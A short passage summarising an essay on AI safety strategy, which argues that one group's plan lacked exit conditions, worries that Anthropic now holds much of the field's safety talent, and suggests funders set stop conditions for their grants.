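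The plan, as the essay describes it, had no exit conditions. It listed steps and assumptions, but not what would count as failure, by when, or what anyone would do about it. The writer was recalling the plan two years later, so some people may have had private limits that the essay leaves out. One reader replied that this was one group's plan, and that others in the field had worked to keep different plans going.

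The plan's supporters invested heavily in Anthropic, which became competitive with OpenAI despite having less computing power. That success has since become a worry. The writer estimates that Anthropic now employs more than half of AI safety talent, adjusted for skill, up from less than half in 2024. If the company is wrong about an important question, or profit distorts its judgement, too few people elsewhere may be able to correct it. Readers objected that plenty of independent organisations remain, especially in policy. Agreeing on a limit in 2024, such as no more than half of the field's talent in one company, would have prompted this argument earlier and given both sides a figure to check.

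The hardest part would have been finding someone to make the decision, because nobody can order a whole field to change course. A single funder can still set conditions for its own grants. If the invented fund had paid for work on voluntary commitments in 2024, its board could have decided then to stop if a leading developer withdrew its promise to pause. In February 2026, the board would have had to either move the money or explain in writing why this case was different.
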